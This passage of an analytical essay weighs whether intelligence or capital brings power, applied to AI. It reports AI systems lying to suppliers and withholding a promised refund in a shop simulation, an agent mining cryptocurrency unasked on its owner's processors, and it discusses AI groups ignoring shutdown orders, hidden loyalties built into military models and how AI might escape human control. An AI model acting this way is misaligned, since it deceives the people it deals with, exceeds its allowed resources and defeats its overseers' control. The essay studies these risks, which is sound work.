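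Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear "necessary but not sufficient". "Necessary" seems too strong for the written test, because 31% of the large-company chief executives scored six or less on its nine-point scale, as did 75% of all men. Some chief executives probably also had an easier route to the top. Men who ran a family firm they had founded or inherited scored about half a standard deviation lower than chief executives of other companies.

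Politicians hold power more directly. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that average intelligence scores in Sweden rose from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so family background explains only a small part of their advantage. But doctors had the highest scores of all the professions studied. Academic economists and political scientists came next, and they had some of the lowest ratings for leadership. Mayors scored a little lower than members of parliament, although many Swedes regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

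The five results are surprisingly similar:

| Group of men | Share of men with a lower score than the group's typical member |
|---|---|
| Swedes earning more than €60,000 a year | About 84% |
| Top 1% of earners in Finland | About 80% |
| Chief executives of large Swedish companies | 83% |
| Swedish mayors | About 75% |
| Swedish members of parliament | About 80% |

(The figures for the Swedish earners, mayors and members of parliament assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

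Patel is therefore right that people near the top are clever, but most are not exceptionally clever. None of the studies covers anyone as powerful as Trump or Stalin, though, and a dictator may need different abilities from a Swedish mayor. The Swedish test also gives everyone in roughly the top 4% the same score, so it can't show whether a genius has any advantage over someone who is merely very bright.

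### A strong link that looks weak at the top

Intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful. Suppose that in a country of a million people, a top job requires three unrelated traits, intelligence, charm and ambition, and that only the top tenth of people in each trait have enough of it. Then 1,000 people qualify, all of them in the top tenth for intelligence. But only about ten of the country's 1,000 most intelligent people also have enough charm and ambition, so about 99% of the people who qualify come from outside that group.

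Real selection is less strict, because a lot of one trait can make up for a lack of another. If intelligence and power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, people who are z standard deviations above average in power are on average ρ × z above average in intelligence. The most powerful person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above average in power. With a correlation of only 0.3, that person is typically about 0.9 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or more intelligent than 82% of people. The Swedish chief executives, whose pay is in the top thousandth, are close to this level.

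Even this modest correlation greatly affects a person's chances of becoming very powerful. Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would be more than seven times as likely to reach the top 0.1% in power as someone of average intelligence. Similarly, in the Swedish data, men in the top 4% on the written test made up 17% of the chief executives of large companies, so they were about five times as likely as other men to get such a job.

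Luck can explain a plateau or a fall at the very top, which this calculation does not. Keuschnigg and colleagues drew on a model from 2012, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains in plain words. In the model, one success makes the next more likely. Moderately able people are much more common than brilliant ones, so those with early luck can outnumber the brilliant at the top. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall over repeated rounds of selection.

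So we would expect the most powerful people to look as Patel describes whether intelligence helped a little or quite a lot. His observation refutes the idea that the cleverest person in a group will end up in charge, but it is much weaker evidence about whether making someone cleverer would make them more powerful.

### Clever groups

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones, whose *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011) reports that within a country, an extra 15 IQ points goes with about 15% higher wages. Between countries, the same difference in average IQ goes with about 150% higher productivity.

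Jones suggests four reasons. People with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more in experiments and support market-friendly policies, all of which can benefit their neighbours. They may also make fewer mistakes in work where one error ruins the product. In such work, a small difference between workers becomes a large difference between factories. If making a computer chip takes 20 steps that must all go right, 82% of chips will work when workers get each step right 99% of the time, but only 36% will work when they get it right 95% of the time.

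Jones took his national averages from the psychologist Richard Lynn, whose numbers are very unreliable. According to a 2023 London School of Economics blog post, nobody has ever explained how Lynn chose which test results to include. For sub-Saharan Africa, a review found that the samples he used had lower scores than those he left out. The post adds that all tests carry cultural assumptions and put people with little schooling at a disadvantage. Rebecca Sear, a professor of psychology, told Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the data have "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever". Jones also cited a study on infectious disease and IQ as an example of how others had used Lynn's numbers. The journal has since retracted that study because of problems with the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public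 health warning?’* (2024).

The pattern doesn't depend entirely on Lynn. In his later book *Hive Mind*, Jones points to Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who used international maths and science tests and also found a much stronger link for countries than for individuals. But they thought their simple estimates overstated how much of the growth the skills had caused. Wealth can also raise scores, since rich countries have better schools and healthier children. Jones cites research linking lead, arsenic and poor nutrition to lower scores. The evidence therefore supports the general idea that skilled people make each other more productive, but not the figure of 150%.

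This part of Patel's argument also makes his conclusion less comforting. If intelligence brings power mainly to groups, the important question is what many AI systems could do together.

### Differences larger than any between people

All of this evidence comes from comparing people with other people. Critics of Patel reply that humans differ very little from one another compared with how much a future AI might differ from all of them. Similarly, someone studying commuters in 1850 might have found that fast walkers lived hardly any further from work than slow ones, and concluded that speed made little difference to where people live. That would have been a mistake, because trains and cars later let cities spread for miles.

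The reply shows that we can't infer from Swedish conscripts what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be powerful. Cars changed cities because the main obstacle was distance, while the main obstacle to Fukuyama's water system is disagreement between people. Language models already do better than most people at some technical work, including many of the biology problems in the uplift trials, and nobody has given them authority because of it. That is only weak evidence for Patel's view, since developers train models to do what users ask and not to seek authority.

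Patel's fourth step is also doubtful for today's chatbots. Companies train them to converse as well as to code, and in experiments they changed people's minds at least as well as campaign adverts did. The interview that best predicted who would run a Swedish company assessed social qualities that some people would count as part of intelligence. A model that improved in these qualities might gain more influence than one that only became a better programmer. But persuading someone in a nine-minute conversation falls far short of having their trust for years.

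### Copies that work together

Patel's essay argued that power requires many people to cooperate. One reader objected that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. People take years to learn to trust each other, and a company puts much of its effort into getting its staff to pursue the same aims. Thousands of copies of one program might need much less time and effort to cooperate. A longer reply to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay adds that human groups have to divide planning, social skill and technical knowledge among different people. One AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of copies.

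This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks AI can't gain power because a lone genius can't. It is less of a problem for Patel, who already expects automated firms to win. The two sides mostly disagree about whether such a group would have to compete in markets and obey laws, or could ignore both.

Copying has limits. Every copy needs computing power, which somebody has to own or pay for. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority will almost always be right. But if 1,000 identical copies with the same accuracy reason the same way from the same facts, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Giving the copies different information would help, but they would still share any blind spot from their training. Copying therefore adds a great deal of labour and coordination, but it improves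 the group's judgement less than the number of copies suggests. The group also has no authority over anyone outside it.

### Keys and lock-picking

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay from the online rationalist community, offers a way to combine Patel's view with that of his critics. It argues that much of human power works like holding a key. A rich man is powerful because banks and companies respond to his signature and passwords, and a king because his subjects accept his birth as a qualification. Intelligence, on this view, is the ability to get in without the key. The title comes from computer security, where "privilege escalation" means turning limited access into access that nobody meant to grant.

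Stalin is a better example of this than of Patel's point. In 1922 he took a party post that his rivals regarded as dull administration, and he used it to put loyal people in important positions. He won the authority that made him powerful partly by scheming. Patel can correctly answer that millions of people still had to obey him, but that doesn't explain why they obeyed Stalin and not Trotsky.

The essay also gives reasons for doubt. People who already have power usually find it easiest to get more, so a clever outsider starts far behind. Suppose one person's power grows by 5% a year, and that of a cleverer rival, who starts with a hundredth as much, grows by 10%. The rival needs 99 years to catch up. If the rival's power doubles every year, it takes about seven. The author suspects that a superintelligence could make such a leap, but isn't sure any individual in history has made one as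 large and as fast. Such a leap may even become harder as people secure more of the world.

The argument that greater intelligence brings greater power is strongest where software controls access. Models have already broken into real computer systems, and a bank's software can't tell whether the owner or a thief typed a password. Authority over people is harder to steal, because people can stop obeying. A forged order from a general's account might move troops for an hour, until someone telephones the general. An intruder who wanted to rule for years would have to keep fooling people or give them a reason to obey.

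### Humans and other animals

People who fear superintelligence often point out that humans rule the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, not stronger. The essay on privilege escalation adds that humans are also better coordinated. A single person on the savannah has little power, and nobody could build a rifle alone from raw materials. Humans have power over lions because large groups of people share knowledge and pass it on, which supports what Patel says about Trevithick and Britain.

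But the comparison also shows a gap in his account of authority. Humans keep chimpanzees in zoos without their consent. Authority and trust explain who has power within a group whose members recognise the same rules, but they explain much less about what one group can do to another. Many of the people Britain conquered, for example, never considered its rule legitimate. When groups come into conflict, technology and organisation can matter more than consent, and both depend on the intelligence of many people.

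The analogy is inexact because chimpanzees had no banks, courts or passwords that humans had to get past, and humans built up their advantage over many thousands of years. Chatbots also still run on computers that companies own, and a government can order a company to switch them off. A group of AI systems that could maintain its own computers and ignore such an order would be more like humans among chimpanzees, and it could be dangerous without anyone trusting it.

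## Does AI strengthen those who already have capital?

The most capable AI systems run in data centres that cost billions of dollars to build, so their owners have an obvious advantage. The full capital view is that AI will also let money buy things it has never reliably bought before, and that people who work for a living will lose most of their leverage.

### When money can buy talent

The blogger L Rudolf L set out this argument at the end of 2024. He imagines labour-replacing AI, which can do nearly all of today's paid work better or more cheaply than people can.

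At present, he points out, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has easily outdone it. A rich investor often can't tell a brilliant engineer from a merely confident one. Brilliant engineers are also rare, and many care more about a project than about pay. Once a program can do brilliant work, anyone who can afford the computers can run as many copies as he likes, however dull the project.

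Most people would lose their main source of power. Workers can strike, quit or join a rival, which gives employers and governments a reason to keep them content. An employer who can replace them cheaply has much less reason to do so. Wages would fall too, since few employers will pay a person $20 for an hour's work if software produces the same result for $1. L Rudolf L accepts that governments might give everyone an income, but people who depended on it would have little to bargain with if a government cut it. He also expects fewer outsiders to rise through exceptional work, so people who were rich when such AI arrived would probably keep their advantage. Patel similarly predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else.

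If copying makes talent cheap, however, people with little money can hire it too. Bezos could still afford more copies than a bicycle shop could, as well as launch pads and fuel, but he would no longer have better engineers. Whether his remaining advantage is decisive depends on how much more a thousand copies can achieve than ten.

The argument also describes a world in which AI does nearly everything, but the path to that world may look different. Suppose a project takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine. One person can then finish ten projects in the time one used to take. If customers want that many, the remaining hour of human work may become more valuable, and wages may rise until AI can do that work too. A period of rising pay would therefore not refute L Rudolf L's argument, but it would give people time to vote for rules that protect them.

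### The intelligence curse

A later essay series, The Intelligence Curse, applies the argument to governments. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. A ruler who lives off oil needs people to run the wells and the port, but he gains little from educating everyone else. Most rich countries rely on their citizens for soldiers and for taxes on their work, so keeping them healthy and educated makes the state stronger. If AI did the work and most of the fighting, a government could get its money from a few AI companies and lose that reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

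The series supports this with older examples of technology changing who mattered to rulers. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers. After ironworking arrived, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

The series concedes that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain, because cultures and institutions change slowly. Outcomes have varied widely among oil states. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been poor, and long-ruling autocrats had governed both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and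 Hertog argue that such rulers decide how much to share partly by judging what threatens their hold on power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its voters have kept their say over the money.

The source of a government's income matters less by itself than whether people can still remove or frighten the government. A state that no longer needed its people's taxes might still have to fear their votes or their refusal to obey. The argument about AI revenue therefore depends heavily on a separate one about force.

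For that reason, the series argues that abundance can't be relied on to solve the problem, since people with no power can't count on keeping what they receive. It also argues against letting one well-meaning company or country get far enough ahead to impose a good outcome, because nobody could correct it if it became corrupt. It recommends instead building technologies that keep workers useful, improve institutions and prevent anyone from monopolising AI.

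### Seizing power with fewer people

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs other people's help, and those people may refuse or warn somebody. Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI workforces could remove this protection. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A leader who could do work on that scale with AI would not have to convince all those people that his aims were acceptable.

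A plot is more likely to fail when it needs more people. Suppose it needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that none of them refuses or informs is about 12%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to three, that chance rises to about 73%.

Hadshar describes several ways to control enough military AI for a coup. An official might have the systems trained to obey him personally, whatever the law requires. A developer might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find and that AI systems then pass on to later models. Someone with a large lead in hacking might take over many systems at once or switch them off. The view that AI strengthens those who already have capital fits only the developer well, because the developer would be using ownership of the technology. An official would be using authority he already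 had, and a hacker might start with neither.

All of this is a forecast, and every army still relies on human soldiers. Hadshar hopes militaries will be cautious about handing weapons to software, though competition between countries might make them rush. She notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because the other forces chose not to intervene. Even then, the plotters depended on the decisions of thousands of people.

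Developers could also train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which might make coups harder than they are now. But 10,000 drones running copies of one model would tend to respond to orders in the same way, so a plotter who found a way around one drone's refusal might get around them all.

Hadshar lists forces that work against the concentration of power. Competition may make strong models widely available, and AI could help citizens see what their governments are doing. Most powerful people would also lose if somebody else took everything, so they have selfish reasons to prevent it. Their resistance seems a real obstacle while several companies and governments have comparable systems, but it would be a much smaller one if automated research gave one of them a large and lasting lead.

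### A contest between unequal sides

Few struggles for influence end with one side taking everything. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in 1980 that helps with the ordinary ones, such as a campaign over a local tax. In its simplest form, each side's share of influence equals its share of the total effort:

weaker side's share = weaker side's effort ÷ total effort

Effort can include money, staff time and anything else that helps. Suppose the stronger side starts with 10 units and the weaker side with 1:

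| What a new tool does | Stronger side | Weaker side | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Multiplies both efforts by five | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Adds 5 to each | 15 | 6 | 29% |
| Multiplies only the weaker side's effort by five | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Multiplies only the stronger side's effort by five | 50 | 1 | 2% |

A tool can therefore make the weaker side five times as productive without increasing its influence. It can also help the weaker side a great deal even when it gives both sides the same thing.

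L Rudolf L's argument fits the last row even if AI companies sell to everyone, because the weaker side may have no money to buy AI. Suppose the stronger side has 10 units, 9 from money and 1 from its members' own work, while the weaker side has 1 unit, all from its members' work. If AI makes money go five times as far, the totals become 46 and 1, and the weaker side's share falls from 9% to 2%.

Campaign software mostly strengthens both sides. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes two American groups working on what chatbots say about candidates. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a platform that tracks the answers and suggests how to shape them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation published research on which sources the chatbots cite most. If both groups become equally good at shaping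 the answers, their efforts may largely cancel out.

Advice that a person needs only once is closer to a fixed benefit for each side than a multiplier of what they already have. A tenant in a dispute may get a competent legal letter from a chatbot, while the landlord's company already has a lawyer and gains little from more letters. The benefit becomes a multiplier again when volume matters, for example if the company uses AI to pursue every tenant who owes it $50.

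Tools that help only the weaker side usually work because the stronger side can't or won't use them. For example, a covert propagandist can invent facts, which a company with a reputation to protect has to avoid doing. Ben Torres Ezrick got his election guide into chatbots' answers partly because larger publishers had blocked the chatbots. Advantages like his tend to disappear when competitors notice them. The stronger side's advantage can last longer because a developer may keep its best model for itself or a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

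Lobbying combines several of these cases. In *AI and Political Lobbying*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) imagined software that maps a legislature's networks, finds undecided members of the committee handling a bill, and writes to each of them. It might also calculate how large a donation would influence a group that a legislator listens to. Human lobbyists charge a lot for this knowledge, so cheap software could help people who have never been able to afford a lobbyist. But Sanders and Schneier expected the biggest institutions to gain most, because good lobbying still takes money to donate and insiders with access to the legislature.

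Some of this was already possible when they wrote. In an early experiment they mention, a language model used summaries of bills and a company's annual filing to judge whether each bill mattered to the company, then drafted letters asking the bills' sponsors for changes. A small charity could use the same method to find the three bills that affect it, which it might otherwise have missed. A large company would gain less because it probably has staff who already read every bill. When both ask a senator for a meeting, though, software does little to offset the company's advantage.

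Open-weight models stop a developer from reserving a capability for the stronger side. In the table, that moves the contest from the last row to the second, and the weaker side's share rises from 2% back to 9%. The share rises further only if one copy is nearly as useful as many, or if the weaker side has some other advantage. A model that runs on a laptop can help a small group a lot, as the experiments on persuasion suggested. A much larger model may be free to download but still need a room full of expensive chips, which makes it closer to bronze than to iron in the ancient example.

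Tullock's general model also raises each side's effort to some power before comparing them, so a lead can count for more or less than its size. With efforts of 10 and 1, squaring them cuts the weaker side's share from 9% to 1%, while taking square roots raises it to 24%. A contest for the top place in a chatbot's answer may be closer to the squared version, because the source in second place may get almost no attention. So AI could change the outcome by making small leads more decisive, even if it multiplied everyone's effort equally.

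### Can skill become capital?

The model assumes that each side's starting resources are fixed, but a group that can earn money with AI could add to its own. The persuasion view and the capital view would then partly overlap, because the group would still use capital to buy its audience but would have earned that capital with a clever AI.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best measure of whether AI can do work that people pay for. It contains 240 real freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. On average, they took a human professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. Reviewers compare an AI agent's version of each project with the professional's and count how often the agent's is at least as good. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported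 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a client tries an agent first, spends $50 on computing and on checking the result, and hires a person for $630 if the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, he would spend $664 on average, more than if he had hired the person straight away. At 41.3%, reached about a year later, he would spend about $420, a third less than hiring the person. On these assumptions, trying an agent first saves money once the success rate passes about 8%.

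The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to the client along the way, so it doesn't measure the share of all jobs that AI can do. Freelancers also have to find clients and win their trust, which is again the problem of exposure. A national chatbot campaign of the kind Chen and colleagues priced would cost about $4 million. A group that cleared $600 on each project would need almost 6,700 projects to pay for it, and as many clients willing to hire a stranger.

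Running a business requires more than finishing a project. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. With newer models and better software, the shop later made a profit in most weeks. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine in Andon Labs' simulation, starting with $500 and finishing the simulated year with about $8,000 on average. It also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. A real owner might have been taken to court for this, so the final balance overstates what the model would have earned them.

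Some AI systems have obtained money outside tests. The best-known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher, connected to X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Somebody else then created a joke cryptocurrency inspired by its posts. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, whose total value briefly passed $1 billion, and admirers sent the chatbot enough coins to make it a millionaire on paper. Because the money came from a rich patron and a wave of speculation, the case is weak evidence of how a typical agent could get rich. But it does show that a chatbot can attract capital through what it writes, without a business.

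Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an agent called ROME used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to. The processors belonged to the agent's owner, which noticed the mining and could stop it. An agent that mined on a stranger's computers might last longer, but anyone who traced it could cut it off.

An AI system can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so whatever it earns normally belongs to the person or company that runs it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow a company that has no human members and is run by software, but other lawyers dispute this. In practice, an AI system can control money in a cryptocurrency wallet, because anyone or anything with the key can spend the coins, but a court can still give orders to the person who runs the system.

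When a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic runs an agent, the company charges for the computing and the customer generally keeps the rest of what the agent earns. Who ends up richer depends on competition. Suppose a freelancer sells a $630 project that takes $10 of computing. If several companies offer equally good models, she might pay little more than $10. If only one company has a model that good, it could charge $500 and she might still accept. But if thousands of freelancers use the same model, they will undercut each other until the client pays perhaps $50 and keeps the savings. Renting a skill that everyone else can rent is therefore unlikely to make people rich unless they start early or own something their competitors can't copy.

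This supports a moderate version of the view that AI strengthens those who already have capital. Someone without capital can use AI to get some, probably more easily than a few years ago. But large and lasting gains are more likely to go to people who own data centres, customer lists or the only model good enough for the job.

### How AI companies spend their own money

The owners of the leading models are best placed to use them for influence, yet in 2026 they spent more than ever on both adverts and lobbyists. They would have little reason to do so if a chatbot could win over voters and legislators by itself.

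OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that investigates government. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

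These amounts are small for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying for half a year cost a tiny fraction of the billions it estimated it had lost in its dispute with the Pentagon. A company might pay that much for a modest chance of a better law even if lobbying rarely worked, so the spending doesn't prove that lobbying is effective. But it suggests that the companies don't think their own models can replace people with access to lawmakers.

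Much larger sums went to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. By April the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

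The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. In the primaries, super PACs that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million by late June and their opponents $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). These figures contradict, at least for the primaries, the complaint by the head of an AI safety group in POGO's article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

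AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress over the whole campaign, by Stan's account. That is less than half of what advertisers spent on the Texas Senate race in four weeks. Their largest bets did badly, as did a much larger one by the cryptocurrency industry, whose tactics they had copied:

| Bet in 2026 | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future against Alex Bores in a New York primary | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
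| Public First for Bores in the same primary | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Leading the Future for Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Cryptocurrency industry against Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race | $64 million | Brown won |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. The two networks' spending on him was about 40% of their primary spending, going by Sledge's slightly lower total of $21.3 million. If only AI money had counted, Tullock's formula would have given his side about 65% of the influence. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had other supporters and also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future was therefore rid of an opponent, but the winner was no friendlier. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who took the group's silence after the result as a sign that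 it knew it hadn't caused the loss. The same article describes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who won a state Senate race after months of attacking AI money.

The networks' success rates look much better than these results. CNBC reported that, at one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. A group can get such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, which claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

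Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on a safe seat can't change who wins, but the winner may remember who helped. Donors may also want other politicians to see what happens to those who oppose them. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that its losses have weakened that fear.

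*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning ones, and most of this was cryptocurrency money. Individual billionaires also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and that Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. However, a wealth tax in California was trailing, which was good news for the people it would have taxed.

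These results show that the biggest spender doesn't always win, but not that the money had no effect. As with the AI-made adverts, any effect is hard to separate from the Democrats' victory, since many of the industries' candidates were Republicans. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, mention a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Donors also tend to spend most where their side is in trouble, which makes spending look less effective than it is.

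Public anger may have made the AI industry's money less useful than other money. Even when an advert praises a candidate, voters can think less of the candidate because of who paid for it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in key races. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

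The companies' reliance on cash fits the capital view's claim that influence needs an audience and access, and that a model supplies neither. But the companies may also have held back from using their models in more powerful ways. OpenAI could reach far more voters by slanting ChatGPT's answers than by buying adverts, at almost no extra cost. If anyone proved it had done so, the company could lose users, contracts and the goodwill of whichever party it had worked against. So the spending is better evidence of what companies can do openly than of what a chatbot could do for an owner willing to take that risk.

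Capital's clearest defeat came in votes on the data centres that AI needs. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The next day, according to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Although only the companies had the money to build and the models to help make their case, voters still had the legal authority to refuse permission.

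## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Supporters of either view can explain almost any single case afterwards to suit their view. When one man's election guide became a leading source for chatbots, an admirer of AI could credit the agents that built it, and a supporter of the capital view could answer that the man had gained control of a channel. Because a view that fits every outcome predicts nothing, each side has to say beforehand which results would count against it.

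### Predictions that could fail

A third possibility belongs beside the two views, because hacking and weapons research can do damage without changing anyone's mind.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion view | At a fixed budget, better models win more votes, signatures or changes of policy | Much better models win no more of these for the same money |
| Capital view | Outcomes follow budget and control of channels, whatever the model | Groups with little money and no audience often beat richer rivals once they have a better model |
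| Technical harm | Damage rises as more people get capable models, with no persuasion and little capital | Access spreads widely and damage doesn't rise, or rises only where attackers are well funded |

The first two predictions are not strict opposites, since doubling either reach or effect doubles the total persuasion. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach varies far more than effect in practice. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The chatbots Chen and colleagues compared fit this pattern, since the most persuasive was less than twice as persuasive as the least.

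That supports the capital view as a description of who has influence now, but it doesn't show what a campaign should buy next. If a better model costs no more than the old one and wins 50% more votes, the extra votes add nothing to the campaign's costs, whereas 50% more exposure costs about 50% more. A fair test therefore compares results at the same total cost.

Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as capital. If a website becomes "capital" as soon as it attracts readers, then by definition no poor person can ever succeed. Supporters of the persuasion view can similarly dismiss any failure by saying that the next model will be good enough.

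### Varying the model and the budget separately

A field experiment could test the first two predictions directly. Suppose a campaign for a local ballot measure has a long list of phone numbers and a chatbot that texts voters, like those CBS News reported some candidates were using in 2026. Researchers randomly divide the list into five groups. One group gets no texts. Each of the other four gets texts under a different combination of model (older or newer) and budget (small or ten times as large). The researchers compare the votes of everyone in each group, including people who never replied.

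The result favours the persuasion view if the newer model wins clearly more votes at both budgets. It favours the capital view if the larger budget wins nearly ten times as many votes and the choice of model hardly matters. If the newer model helps only when the budget is large, a good model would be worth most to people who already have money.

Several things could confound the result. The newer model might write a better opening text, so more people reply. This would be a gain in exposure even though the model caused it, so researchers should record replies and votes separately. A rival campaign might respond to the larger effort but ignore the smaller one. If the experiment used social media adverts instead of texts, the platform's software might show each version to different kinds of people.

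### Why the experiment needs so many people

Suppose one person in twenty in a group talks to the chatbot, and it moves those people by 10 points. Averaged over the whole group, the shift is half a point. To detect a difference d between two groups in which about a share p votes yes, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a vote near 50% and a shift of half a percentage point, n = 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005², or about 157,000.

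| Difference between groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |

One group of 157,000 is larger than the survey site Prolific's active American membership, which Chen and colleagues put at around 110,000. Each person in the four groups that get texts counts in both the comparison of models and the comparison of budgets, so about 78,500 people per group would be enough to detect a half-point difference in either comparison. Finding out whether the newer model's advantage changes by half a point with the budget would take four times as many people, or 1.26 million in all.

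Measuring people's opinions beforehand reduces the sample a study needs. If those earlier answers explain three quarters of the variation in how people vote, the required sample falls from 157,000 to about 39,000. But ballots are secret, so researchers have to ask people how they voted, and many won't answer.

These numbers are part of the reason most studies measure opinions in a laboratory or an online survey, where everyone has the conversation and a few hundred people per group can be enough. But changes in opinion may not predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. However, the versions of the chatbot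 that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. An instruction to use facts was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

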